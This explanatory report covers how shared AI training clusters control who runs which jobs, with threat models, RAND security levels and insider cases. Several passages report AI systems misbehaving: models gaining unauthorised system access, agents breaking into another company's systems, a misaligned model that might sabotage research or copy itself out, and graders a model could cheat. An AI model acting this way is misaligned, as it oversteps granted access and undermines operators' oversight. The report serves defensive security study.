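# Who may run which workloads on shared AI training clusters

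## What a training cluster is and why it is shared

An AI training cluster is a large group of computers that work together to train neural networks. Companies, universities and governments build them because the largest models need thousands of specialised chips at once, far more than one machine can hold. Most clusters serve more than one project. Research teams, automated services, AI agents and sometimes outside customers run programs on the same hardware, so someone has to decide who may run what, when, and with access to which data.

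Three mechanisms control how workloads share a training cluster. Access rules determine who may submit a program and what that program may read or change. Scheduling determines when it runs and on which machines. Isolation keeps programs apart while they run. Computer centres relied on all three long before large language models existed. AI training clusters differ in what they hold, above all the weights of a frontier model, which are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without having paid to train it.

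In this report, a workload is a program run on the cluster, together with its code, data, credentials and network access. A job is one submitted run of a workload. A job's principal is the person, service account (an identity that belongs to a program) or AI agent it acts for. A tenant is a team or organisation that shares the cluster and should be kept separate from the others.

### The machine

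The basic part of a training cluster is the GPU (graphics processing unit), a chip that does many arithmetic operations at once. GPUs sit in nodes, each of which is one computer with its own processors, memory and operating system. For years, a node usually held eight GPUs. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes such nodes at Acme, a data centre of Shanghai AI Laboratory, in 2023. Each had two processors and eight Nvidia A100 GPUs. The GPUs were connected by NVLink, Nvidia's short-range link, which is much faster than an ordinary network. Newer designs extend the fast links across many nodes. In Meta's version of Nvidia's GB200 system, 72 GPUs in two racks form a single NVLink group, according to Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*. No single node's operating system manages all the GPUs that these links connect.

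The back-end network carries traffic between GPUs in different parts of the cluster, beyond the reach of the fast links. A large training run spreads the model and its data over thousands of GPUs, which exchange results at every step, so a slow link can hold up the whole run. To avoid delay, the back-end network uses RDMA (remote direct memory access). In ordinary networking, the operating system handles data entering and leaving a machine. With RDMA, a network card reads or writes another machine's memory directly, and neither machine's operating system handles the individual transfer. Any checks the operating system would have made on that traffic must therefore happen elsewhere. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026) examines a Microsoft Azure cluster in which every GPU has its own network card for RDMA traffic. A separate front-end network usually carries logins and connections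 outside the cluster.

All nodes also connect to shared storage, normally a parallel file system, which spreads files over many servers so that many nodes can read at once. It holds the training data, code, logs and checkpoints. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights, usually with the state of the training run, from which the run can restart after a failure. Long runs fail often enough to need many checkpoints, so the weights, the cluster's most valuable asset, may be stored there in dozens of copies.

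The control plane is the set of services that accept, authorise, place and stop jobs. Two open-source systems, Slurm and Kubernetes, are common in this role. Slurm comes from supercomputing. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory led its early development, the first release came out in 2002, and Nvidia bought its main developer, SchedMD, in December 2025. A central controller accepts jobs and assigns nodes to them, and a small background program on each node starts and watches the processes. Kubernetes began at Google and runs containers, which package a program with the files it needs and share the kernel (the core of the operating system) of the node they run on. Users and other programs send requests to its API server, and further components place and start the containers. Slurm is designed mainly for jobs that end and give back their nodes, while Kubernetes was developed mainly for services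 that keep running. Operators add queues and quotas to Kubernetes for training work. Acme used Slurm on one of its two language-model clusters and Kubernetes on the other.

*Meta's GB200 cluster* (Lockwood, 8 June 2026) records 83,000 GPUs in five buildings, drawing 150 megawatts. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis is larger, with 550,000 GPUs in operation according to *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Tom's Hardware, September 2026). A site is not necessarily one cluster, because the buildings of one data centre may not share a network, as the research organisation Epoch AI notes. A network can also span sites, and Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a network layer that joins GPUs across several data centres and regions.

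Training jobs have grown along with the clusters. According to slides by two Meta engineers, Arnold and Bowman (2025), the company's clusters had about 6,000 GPUs in 2022, and its jobs used 128 to 512. A year later the clusters had 16,000 to 24,000 GPUs, and a job used 16,000. Sharing a cluster is a different problem when one job uses nearly all of it than when dozens of smaller jobs run side by side.

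### The workloads

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text and other data, is the job that needs nearly all of a training cluster. It occupies a large block of GPUs for weeks or months, and a fault in one node can stop the whole run.

In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to favor what scored well. When the tasks involve tools, the model also runs code, searches or operates other software. Such a job therefore includes a part that updates weights, a part that generates text, and a set of sandboxes, which are restricted environments for running untrusted code.

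Evaluation measures what a checkpoint can do, usually in many short jobs. Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) points out that interactive services have strict limits on the wait for the first word and on the pauses after it. Inference therefore fits badly into a queue. Acme kept its public-facing inference on a separate cluster, but evaluation and reinforcement learning both need inference inside the training cluster.

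Shared clusters also run small experiments. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) describes an academic cluster with a broad mix of them, from debugging runs to interactive sessions in which a researcher types commands on a live node. Safety research overlaps with all of these workloads. Safety teams look inside models for signs of how they reach an answer, deliberately provoke bad behaviour, and retrain copies to see what changes. This work needs few GPUs compared with pretraining, but it often requires the weights themselves, which is unusually wide access for such a small user of the cluster.

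A small share of jobs can use most of a cluster's GPU time. On Kalos, one of the two Acme clusters, pretraining made up 3.2% of jobs and used 94.0% of GPU time between March and August 2023, while evaluation made up 92.9% of jobs and used 0.8%. Those figures predate the spread of large-scale reinforcement learning with tools. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) still reports only 763 GPU-hours for the released reinforcement-learning run, against roughly 35,000 for further pretraining of an existing model. But the developer is small, and the figures leave out tests and discarded runs. Reinforcement learning's share of GPU time is probably much higher at a frontier laboratory.

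### Why operators pool the machines

Giving each team its own GPUs can waste capacity. *DeepShare* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement on a university cluster of 219 GPUs, which its operators had divided into 12 parts with fixed monthly quotas. Over one week, the GPUs' average compute utilisation was 19.8%, while short jobs, with a median running time under 30 minutes, waited a median of 47 minutes to start. Groups submitted work in bursts, filled their quota, and later left the same GPUs idle while others queued.

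This is decent evidence against fixed quotas, though the utilisation figure mixes GPUs nobody was using with GPUs a job held but barely used. Some of the waiting also came from a first-come, first-served queue that put short jobs behind long ones, and pooling alone would not fix that. Jobs that train language models also tend to keep their GPUs busy. Median utilisation at Acme was 97% on one cluster and 99% on the other.

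For an AI laboratory, the better argument for sharing a cluster is probably that it allows larger runs. If four teams each have a separate 256-GPU cluster, none of them can start a 768-GPU run even when three of the clusters are idle, but they could if the GPUs were pooled. The teams also need the same files. Reinforcement learning starts from a pretraining checkpoint, which is also studied in evaluation and safety work, and copying it to four clusters would take time and create four places to secure.

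Sharing computers to save money is older than AI clusters. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, listed the use of separate computers for separate applications as a cost of inadequate security. Its panel guessed that computers safe enough to share would cut the cost of running systems with classified data by perhaps 20 to 40 percent. The risk of sharing, then as now, was that a malicious user could have a legitimate account and permission to run programs.

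The rest of this report uses an invented cluster as its example. It has 128 nodes with 8 GPUs each (1,024 GPUs in all), a back-end network, one shared file system and one control plane. Four teams at the same laboratory share it. Their agreed shares are 640 GPUs for pretraining, 256 for reinforcement learning, 64 for evaluation and 64 for safety. If the pretraining team wants to run on 768 GPUs, it has to borrow 128 GPUs (16 nodes) from the other three teams.

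### The path of a job

Suppose a researcher on the evaluation team wants to use two nodes to test last night's checkpoint on a set of programming problems. When she logs in, an identity service verifies who she is. The control plane then checks whether she may submit jobs on the evaluation team's account, and the storage system separately checks whether she may read the checkpoint, which belongs to the pretraining team. These two permissions are often stored in different systems with different administrators, so the records may not agree.

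The job next goes through admission control, an automatic check that accepts, changes or rejects it before it enters the queue. The check might reject a request for 100 nodes from a team with a share of 8, add a missing time limit, or refuse a container from an unknown source. Access rules at this step apply to the contents of the request as well as to who submitted it.

The scheduler then orders the waiting jobs and finds two suitable nodes. It starts all the job's processes together or not at all, which engineers call gang scheduling. If no nodes are free, it may stop a less important job to make room, which is called preemption. In the scheduler that Wang and colleagues built, a job first waits in its own team's queue and moves to the cluster-wide queue only if it fits within the team's limit.

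Once the background program on each node has started a job's processes, isolation matters most. The operating system limits which memory, files and devices the job can use, and network rules limit which machines it can reach. The scheduler does not enforce these limits, and approval at submission covers only the request, not everything the program later does. An evaluation job, for example, can have access to a model checkpoint and also run code that no person wrote. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* reports that in one Acme job on HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems, loading the model and preparing data took 29.5% of the time, and testing the programs the model had written took another 19.0%.

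When the job ends, the node should kill leftover processes and clear GPU memory and local disks, and the job's credentials should expire. Isolation depends on this clean-up because the next tenant on the node could otherwise read what the last one left behind. The control plane also records the GPU-hours used, which the scheduler may count against the evaluation team the next time its jobs compete for nodes.

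### Four guarantees

Operators of shared systems aim for four guarantees, and a cluster can provide one without the others. For example, it could divide GPU time fairly while letting every job read every file.

Mediation means checking every access to a protected resource against the rules. The classic account is Anderson's reference monitor. The rules can be written as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file, program or device, and the permitted actions, such as read or write, in each cell. The reference monitor compares every attempted access with that table. The mechanism that implements it must be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

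The report applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the day. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own part of memory, but the operating system switched that check off while working on a program's behalf, so the check was not always in force. If the operating system itself was counted as the monitor, the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely. A modern cluster does badly by that standard, since the Linux kernel alone has tens of millions of lines of code. The concept also assumes correct identification of users, physical security, protected communications and working hardware. It governs access to data but not later use, so a researcher who may read a checkpoint and write to a public folder can copy the checkpoint into that folder without breaking a rule in the table.

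Separation means that one tenant's job cannot read, alter or signal to another's except through permitted channels. Its strictest form comes from Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, who called it noninterference. Take any sequence *w* of commands by all users of a system. Delete every command that came from group *G*. If a user *u* outside the group would see exactly the same output either way, whatever the sequence, then *G* does not interfere with *u*:

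view(*u*, *w*) = view(*u*, *w* without the commands of *G*)

This covers more than a table of permissions does, because it includes anything people can learn or notice, even without using a forbidden file.

A pooled cluster fails the strict test because when the reinforcement-learning team submits a large job, the safety team's job may start later, and the safety team can see the delay. The laboratory would have to go back to fixed machines for each team to remove this effect. Goguen and Meseguer also allow for weaker policies, in which only certain commands must have no visible effect, and operators of real clusters aim for something like this. Their definition covers only the outputs included in the model of the system. If the model leaves out how long an operation takes, a proof of noninterference does not rule out a signal sent through timing.

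Performance isolation means that one tenant's load does not slow or stop another's job. Dedicated GPUs alone do not provide it, because jobs on different nodes still share the network and storage. At Acme, evaluation jobs slowed each other down when they loaded models from remote storage at the same time. On the example cluster, a burst of evaluation jobs could similarly delay the pretraining run in saving a checkpoint.

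Fair share means that, over time, each tenant can get its agreed part of the compute. Wang and colleagues measure this by dividing the number of GPUs a tenant currently holds for guaranteed jobs by its quota or its current demand for such jobs, whichever is smaller. Suppose the evaluation team has a quota of 64 GPUs. If it wants 48 for guaranteed jobs and holds 24, it scores 0.5. If it wants 200 and holds 64, it scores 1, because demand above the quota doesn't count.

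## What attackers want from a training cluster, and how it differs from an ordinary cloud

Many of today's techniques for keeping workloads apart come from commercial clouds, where a provider rents computing to thousands of customers who have no reason to trust each other. A typical customer runs small, independent jobs, such as a web shop or a payroll system, and one can crash without stopping the others. The provider treats every customer as a possible attacker and draws its main boundary around each customer's account.

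A training cluster at an AI laboratory runs a few very large jobs, nearly all for one employer, and these jobs read the same weights, data and code. So isolating every account from the others would stop people from doing their work.

### How the differences affect security

An attacker who breaks into one customer's machine on an ordinary cloud gets that customer's data and must break in again to reach the next customer's. On a training cluster, a single checkpoint may be worth more than everything else on the disks. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The figures are dated, but someone who steals the weights still avoids the cost of training. The report also counts at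 least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model's weights leaked permanently.

The size of the weights helps the defender a little. Frontier models take up terabytes, and one terabyte crosses a 10-gigabit-per-second link in a little over 13 minutes. If outbound traffic from the cluster were limited to one megabyte per second, the same copy would take more than 11 days, which gives a security team time to notice. The limit only helps if it applies to every copy of the weights. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines and laptops. RAND lists such extra copies as a separate attack path, because a thief can target the least protected one.

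The large jobs are also fragile, since one bad node can hold up all the others. The 768-GPU run on the example cluster uses 96 nodes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each node has a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.99⁹⁶ ≈ 0.62

If about one node in a 96-node cluster failed each day, an ordinary cloud running a separate job on each node would lose about one customer's job a day. A training run that spans all 96 nodes would be interrupted on most days. An attacker who controls a single node can stop the whole run deliberately. If the run saves a checkpoint every hour, a crash destroys half an hour of work on average, or 384 GPU-hours at eight GPUs per node, and restarting takes more time.

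A node that sends wrong numbers can do more damage than one that stops. In the simplest form of distributed training, each of *N* nodes works on different data and proposes a change *c* to the weights. The cluster then applies the average:

new weights = old weights + (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ) / *N*

Plain averaging doesn't check whether a contribution is honest, so an attacker who controls one of *N* nodes can move the average by any chosen amount *d* by adding *N* × *d* to that node's proposal. Every node then continues from the altered weights. The attack would be harder in practice, because real training programs often cap the size of a step and large runs usually split the model itself over several GPUs.

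Researchers also need to run new code every day. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes research workloads as diverse and fast-changing, and says the company sometimes has to allow exceptions to its rules and compensate with other controls. A cloud provider runs unknown code too, but that code can normally reach only its owner's data. At a laboratory, the newest and least-tested code often needs access to the weights, because its purpose is to change or study them.

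Colleagues trust each other by default, usually with good reason, since the evaluation team can't test a checkpoint it isn't allowed to read. Security specialists disagree about how far this trust should extend. Some of the experts RAND consulted said weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or not worthwhile. OpenAI seems to have become stricter. In *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, Wilkins relays a Financial Times report that the company was limiting how many employees could see sensitive work such as new algorithms.

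### What there is to steal or damage

Attackers may want a training cluster's algorithms, training data and computing time, as well as the model's weights. They may also want to damage the model's integrity, so that its weights differ from what honest training would have produced.

Algorithms here are the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. It gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen this method before it was published could have improved every model they trained afterwards, but would not have had a model to run. Stolen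 weights are useful almost at once, whereas a thief needs chips, data and engineers to profit from an algorithm.

Algorithms are much harder to contain, though. A page of notes is about five kilobytes, which passes through the one-megabyte-per-second exit in five milliseconds. Someone can also memorize the notes and leave with them that way.

Training data is less attractive to steal, since developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from companies that also sell it to others. Tampering is the bigger worry, because an attacker who can add documents to the training set may be able to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input switches on.

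Attackers may want to steal a training cluster's computing time or to waste it. A thief who wants free GPU-hours has good reason to keep the cluster running well and stay unnoticed, while a saboteur can set the laboratory back just by making jobs fail, because the lost hours can't be recovered.

An attack on integrity may be the hardest to notice, because the training run still finishes but the model does something its developers did not intend. Limiting outbound bandwidth does not prevent this kind of attack, since neither the weights nor any other large file leaves the cluster.

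### Who can already reach what

How much an attacker can do depends heavily on where they start.

| Adversary | What they can already reach | Assets most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Public websites, staff email, leaked passwords | Weights and algorithms, usually through someone else's account |
| Insider | Code, data and the job queue; for some staff, the weights | All five |
| Co-tenant | The same network, storage and control plane, sometimes the same node | Computing time; data and weights if separation fails |
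| Operator | Hardware, firmware, disks and the control plane | All five |
| Supplier | Whatever the laboratory installs from them or sends to them | Integrity; any data or model they handle |
| Model being trained | Its sandbox, its tools and any credentials its job carries | Integrity, computing time and its own weights |

An outsider who steals a researcher's password gains an insider's access, and the access rules alone provide no way to distinguish the two people. RAND expects measures against insiders to work against such impostors as well.

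Suppliers' workers can gain unauthorised use of a model without access to the training cluster. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case that came to light through an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, which is a password that lets a program call a service. They did unassigned work with Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, which was closely guarded and among the company's most capable. They took no weights and did not break into the company's core networks.

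The table includes the model itself, which has no counterpart in an ordinary cloud. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) classes a misaligned model (one that pursues something other than what its developers intended) as a distinct form of insider threat, since it might sabotage research or copy itself out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had deliberately switched off their cyber safeguards for an evaluation, and a mistake in a third party's test environment left the models connected to the internet. These incidents are weak evidence about what a model would attempt during its own training, but better evidence that a model will sometimes use access that nobody meant to give it.

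### RAND's five security levels

RAND's scale, from SL1 to SL5, gives laboratories a shared way to state how strong an attacker their defences should stop. RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 ways to steal weights. Experts then rated how feasible each attack was for five classes of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND adds a defence at the lowest level where attackers have a realistic chance of carrying out the attack it addresses, defined as a score above 1. Each level also includes all the defences from the levels below.

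Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce RAND's definitions of the attackers. The numbers are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 | No access or tools in place |
| SL2 | Professionals after easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Own hacking tools, no inside access |
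| SL3 | Criminal groups | Ten experienced people, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no inside access |
| SL3 | Insiders | Far fewer resources and less expertise | Far less | Real access, for example as a senior researcher |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies, standard operations | 100 people, one year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers |
| SL5 | The most capable states, top priorities | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | Access built up over decades |

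SL1 is mostly ordinary good practice on a modern platform. At SL2, a laboratory keeps the weights on servers, encrypts them when they move and logs sensitive access. SL2 is designed for an attacker who starts outside, even though RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. On the example cluster, a laboratory could meet SL2 and still have no good protection against a pretraining researcher who copies a checkpoint she is allowed to read.

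At SL3, fewer people have access, and they reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. Sensitive requests need approval from more than one person. RAND also wants two independent layers of defence, so that a single failure does not let an attacker through. It put insiders and criminal gangs at the same level because it judged that stopping them takes a similar investment, although the measures needed for each only partly overlap.

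At SL4, RAND assumes that a state agency can get past software, so hardware has to enforce the critical limits, including the rate at which data leaves the weight store. SL4 also raises the number of layers to four and adds confidential computing, in which the processor protects data in use even from the machine's operator. SL5 requires eight layers and a completely isolated network for all weights not in production use. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

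The levels are organised expert opinion, and nobody has tested them by attacking clusters at each one. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND presents the levels as a planning guide, not as a complete standard or a compliance scheme.

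A more serious limit for a shared cluster is that the scale covers only theft, copying and mimicry of weights. RAND explicitly excludes integrity and availability. Some of its measures would help protect those too, such as regularly checking systems against a known good configuration. But an outside observer can infer little from a high level about whether an employee could spoil a training run.

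### Successors to the scale, and where laboratories stand

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's work in July 2026 without changing the weight levels. Their new levels for algorithms, ISL1 to ISL5, assume the same five attackers but cover 44 attack methods, including overheard conversations, visible screens and former employees. The main defence is to divide knowledge so that few people have all of it. A laboratory can aim for different levels, perhaps 4 for its weights and 2 for its algorithms. That may be sensible because the stricter algorithm levels would restrict how researchers talk, travel and work together.

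In the first draft of a standard, dated March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues try to turn SL5 into something a laboratory could build by 2028 or 2029. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from frontier laboratories. Unlike RAND's scale, the draft covers integrity and availability as well as secrecy.

It puts every system that needs direct access to the most sensitive weights, including training systems, inside "weight enclaves". Each enclave sits in a single facility and may run only tested and signed code. AI models run their experiments outside the enclaves. The surrounding network has no connection to the outside world. Each enclave's outgoing bandwidth is physically limited, so larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives.

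These rules conflict with much of what makes a shared cluster useful. A researcher who changes her training code every morning would need it tested and signed each time. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the rules might make it impossible to train across several sites, which Meta's newer networks are meant to support. They also leave measures specifically against misaligned models to later versions.

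The speaker in *Security* said that laboratories' current positions on the scale are not public and that he or she could only estimate them. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is closest to SL3, because it is meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and employees, among other attackers, but not state programmes that target the company specifically.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets a higher security aim for the industry as a whole than for Anthropic itself. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi, the policy names RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) and recommends protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now argues some commitments only make sense if other companies match them, because it might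 otherwise fall behind. Zvi objects that a company should be trying hard to do what it says everyone ought to do.

A recommendation to the industry does not show that Anthropic has reached SL4. Its offline monitoring of insiders did not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's own report.

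### The ByteDance intern

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with AI training. After posts about the case spread on Chinese social media in October, ByteDance confirmed the dismissal (Fortune, 2024). The company said in a statement, quoted by Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training*, that he had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in its commercial technology team, where he worked. It had also informed his university and industry associations.

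The rumours went much further, claiming millions of dollars in damage and the involvement of thousands of GPUs. ByteDance rejected those claims, according to Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million*. The company maintained that its official projects and other business had not suffered. Neither version is easy to check, since ByteDance had reason to play down the damage and the larger claims came from social media.

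In November ByteDance sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), citing the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily, reports the company's claim that he tampered with the project's code in June and July because he was unhappy with how resources were allocated. A district court in Beijing's Haidian area accepted the case, Chen reported in the South China Morning Post. ByteDance declined to comment on the suit, according to Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024). It is unclear whether the court has ruled since, so the details of the suit should count as allegations.

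ByteDance says the intern damaged a project inside his own team, so isolating teams from one another would not have stopped him. Limits on outgoing traffic would not have helped either, because he is not accused of taking anything. Having a second person review code changes might have helped. If the "resources" in the alleged motive were GPUs, which is plausible for a training team, the attack grew out of a dispute over who could use the cluster.

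### Whether insiders matter more than co-tenants

On a cluster used by only one laboratory, the claim that insiders matter more is nearly true by definition, because everyone who shares the machines works for the laboratory. A researcher who is allowed to read a checkpoint doesn't need to spy on a neighbouring job's memory to get it. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but differed widely on how feasible side-channel attacks are. These attacks infer secrets from effects such as timing or power use, and are one way a co-tenant can get around separation.

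However, public evidence gives little support for any ranking. The ByteDance case shows that insider sabotage is a realistic worry, but one case cannot show how common it is, and RAND warns that most advanced attacks never become public. Even a trusted colleague's job may contain a supplier's software or code recently written by a model, which runs with whatever access she has. The example laboratory therefore has reason to keep its four teams' jobs apart even if all its employees are honest.

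Rented clusters are the best case against the claim. There, the co-tenant may be anyone the provider accepts as a customer, who can run code nearby without having passed a job interview or sharing an employer with the victim. Noor and colleagues list prompt leaks between tenants among the risks of sharing memory for inference. Renting also exposes customers to the operator, whose staff and control plane may have power over every customer's machines. This applies to large laboratories too. OpenAI, for example, built its research infrastructure on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

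Renting adds adversaries without removing any, because the customer's own employees still have the access they had before. How much risk a co-tenant adds depends on what the customers share. If each rents whole nodes, a co-tenant can attack only the network, the storage and the control plane. If they share a node or even a single GPU, a co-tenant has more to attack. For a company of five people that rents part of a node, other customers on the same machine are probably a bigger risk than the staff. When a laboratory with hundreds of researchers rents entire buildings, an attacker can still reach the weights more easily through the accounts of the laboratory's own people.

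## How an AI laboratory decides who may run a job

An AI laboratory can base its decision about a job on five inputs:

decision = *f*(principal, code, data, network, compute)

The decision depends on the job's principal, code, data, network access, and compute. The principal is the person or program the job acts for, and the code includes everything the job loads while it runs. The data are the files the job will read, sometimes including model weights. Network access is the set of machines the job can reach, and compute is the number of GPUs requested. The laboratory can allow the job, refuse it, or ask someone to approve it.

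Many everyday access rules depend only on the principal. For example, evaluation staff may use the cluster and visitors may not. Such a rule must either allow all of a person's jobs or refuse them all. Suppose the researcher on the evaluation team runs a reviewed test program on Monday, with last night's checkpoint and no internet connection. On Tuesday she wants to run a package she found online an hour ago, with the same checkpoint and an open connection. She is as trustworthy as she was on Monday, but refusing both jobs would stop her work, and allowing both would let whoever wrote the package use her access. A rule about the principal would also have admitted the ByteDance intern, who, according to the company, worked on the team whose project he damaged.

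Laboratories therefore add checks at several points between login and the start of a job, and most of these checks cover only one or two of the five inputs.

### Establishing who is asking

A login check takes a password, usually a second proof such as a physical security key, and some information about the device. It produces a session, which lets the person keep working without proving her identity at every command. In 2024 OpenAI used a Microsoft identity service that adjusts its checks to the apparent risk of a new session and detects unusual logins. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's account of how it implemented its ASL-3 standard, also describes a control on the device itself, which allows staff computers to run only approved programs. Device controls matter because malware can wait until a person has logged in and then use her session to issue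 commands, which the login check can't distinguish from her own.

The control plane next looks up what she may do. In role-based access control, administrators assign people to roles, such as evaluation researcher, and attach a list of permitted actions to each role. The system takes an identity and a requested action and returns yes or no. Keeping roles narrow can require many of them. If the example laboratory wanted a separate role for every combination of team and permission to use weights, training data, internet access and large jobs, its four teams would need 4 × 2⁴ = 64 roles. Administrators can avoid that work by creating a few broad roles that permit too much. OpenAI tried to counter this by adding GPT-4 to AccessManager, its internal service for access requests. An employee searches for a resource, the model suggests a specific role, and people check the suggestion.

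Attribute-based access control uses labels on the person, the data and the job to decide whether the job may run. A rule might allow a job if it belongs to the same project as the checkpoint and has no internet access. One such rule can replace dozens of roles and can combine several of the five inputs. But a wrong label can lead to a wrong decision. For example, if someone copies a checkpoint into a folder labelled as test data, the system will treat the weights as test data.

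Nightly tests run when nobody is there to log in, so they use a service account. Any program that presents the account's credential gets the account's permissions, whoever started the program. This becomes a problem when many programs share a credential, because administrators can't withdraw it from one job without cutting off the rest, and the logs may not show which job used it. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which its AI agents broke into another company's systems, says that, by design, many research workloads shared one credential for an internal software-package service. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing (always-on) access to systems holding weights or customer data.

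Short-lived credentials replace standing access with a token that expires, perhaps after an hour. Someone who steals a one-hour token at a random moment can use it for 30 minutes on average, which is long enough to move 2.25 terabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. Expiry therefore protects weights only if outgoing traffic is also limited. A 30-day pretraining run needs 720 one-hour tokens, too many for anyone to approve by hand, so a program has to renew them. An attacker who controls that program, or the job it serves, keeps access for as long as the run lasts.

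### Checking what the job contains

Admission control accepts, changes or rejects a job based on the whole request, including the container, the files to attach, the network settings and the number of GPUs. In Kubernetes, this happens after the permission check. For example, a role may let the evaluation researcher create jobs, but an admission rule can still reject a job that would run with administrator rights on the node. OpenAI used admission rules in 2024 to limit what containers could do and which networks they could reach.

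An approved container can download a new program after it starts, and admission control will not run again. The same container name can also point to different contents later, unless the request includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the exact version. Administrators must also decide whether to admit every job unchecked or refuse every job while the checking service is down. Admitting them will be tempting when a thousand expensive GPUs are sitting idle.

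Signed code closes part of this gap. A colleague reviews a change, the build system turns the approved version into a container and signs it, and the cluster starts only containers with a valid signature. Anthropic's ASL-3 measures include signed code changes, additional reviews for some changes, and named teams responsible for critical parts of the code. OpenAI required several people to approve changes to its deployed infrastructure code. Both companies describe these rules mainly for infrastructure code, which changes more slowly than the code for a researcher's daily experiments.

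A valid signature means the code has not changed since approval, but the reviewer may have misunderstood the code. Anthropic's experience with reinforcement-learning environments, the sets of tasks and graders on which a model trains, suggests how review fails under pressure. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, and required each repaired one to pass a new certification. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct automated warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The flaws were mostly accidental, such as broken tasks and graders that a model could cheat, but a reviewer who misses an accidental flaw would probably also miss one that somebody had tried to hide.

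### Asking a second person

In 2023 Anthropic recommended a design in which nobody has permanent access to critical systems. Employees have to ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. By May 2025 the company had automated this process for access to its own model weights. The employee confirms their identity with a physical security key and writes a justification. A second person approves at the time of the request, and the permission then expires. OpenAI's 2024 rules also required more than one person to approve access to storage that held weights.

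How much a second person's approval helps depends on how carefully that person checks the request. Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance of taking over any one account. Once he has an account, he needs only the approver's consent to run a job. If a busy approver accepts 95 percent of false requests, his chance of success falls only from 1 percent to 0.95 percent. It would fall to 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 percent, if he had to take over the approver's account independently as well. An approver who sees only "debugging an evaluation" can't do much better than the busy one. She could if the request named the exact code version, checkpoint and network settings, and if a later change to any of them cancelled the approval.

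Anthropic does not promise that its controls will stop the people most likely to pass through this check. ASL-3 covers employees only narrowly, because it excludes "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have or can request access to systems that process weights. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates this exclusion to 14 May 2025, the month the company activated ASL-3. Anthropic reasoned that large numbers of people would more likely misuse a model by getting round its safeguards than by stealing it, and that few employees could carry out a theft. That argument is reasonable for amateurs seeking help with weapons, but less reassuring about a single well-placed employee working for a competitor or a government.

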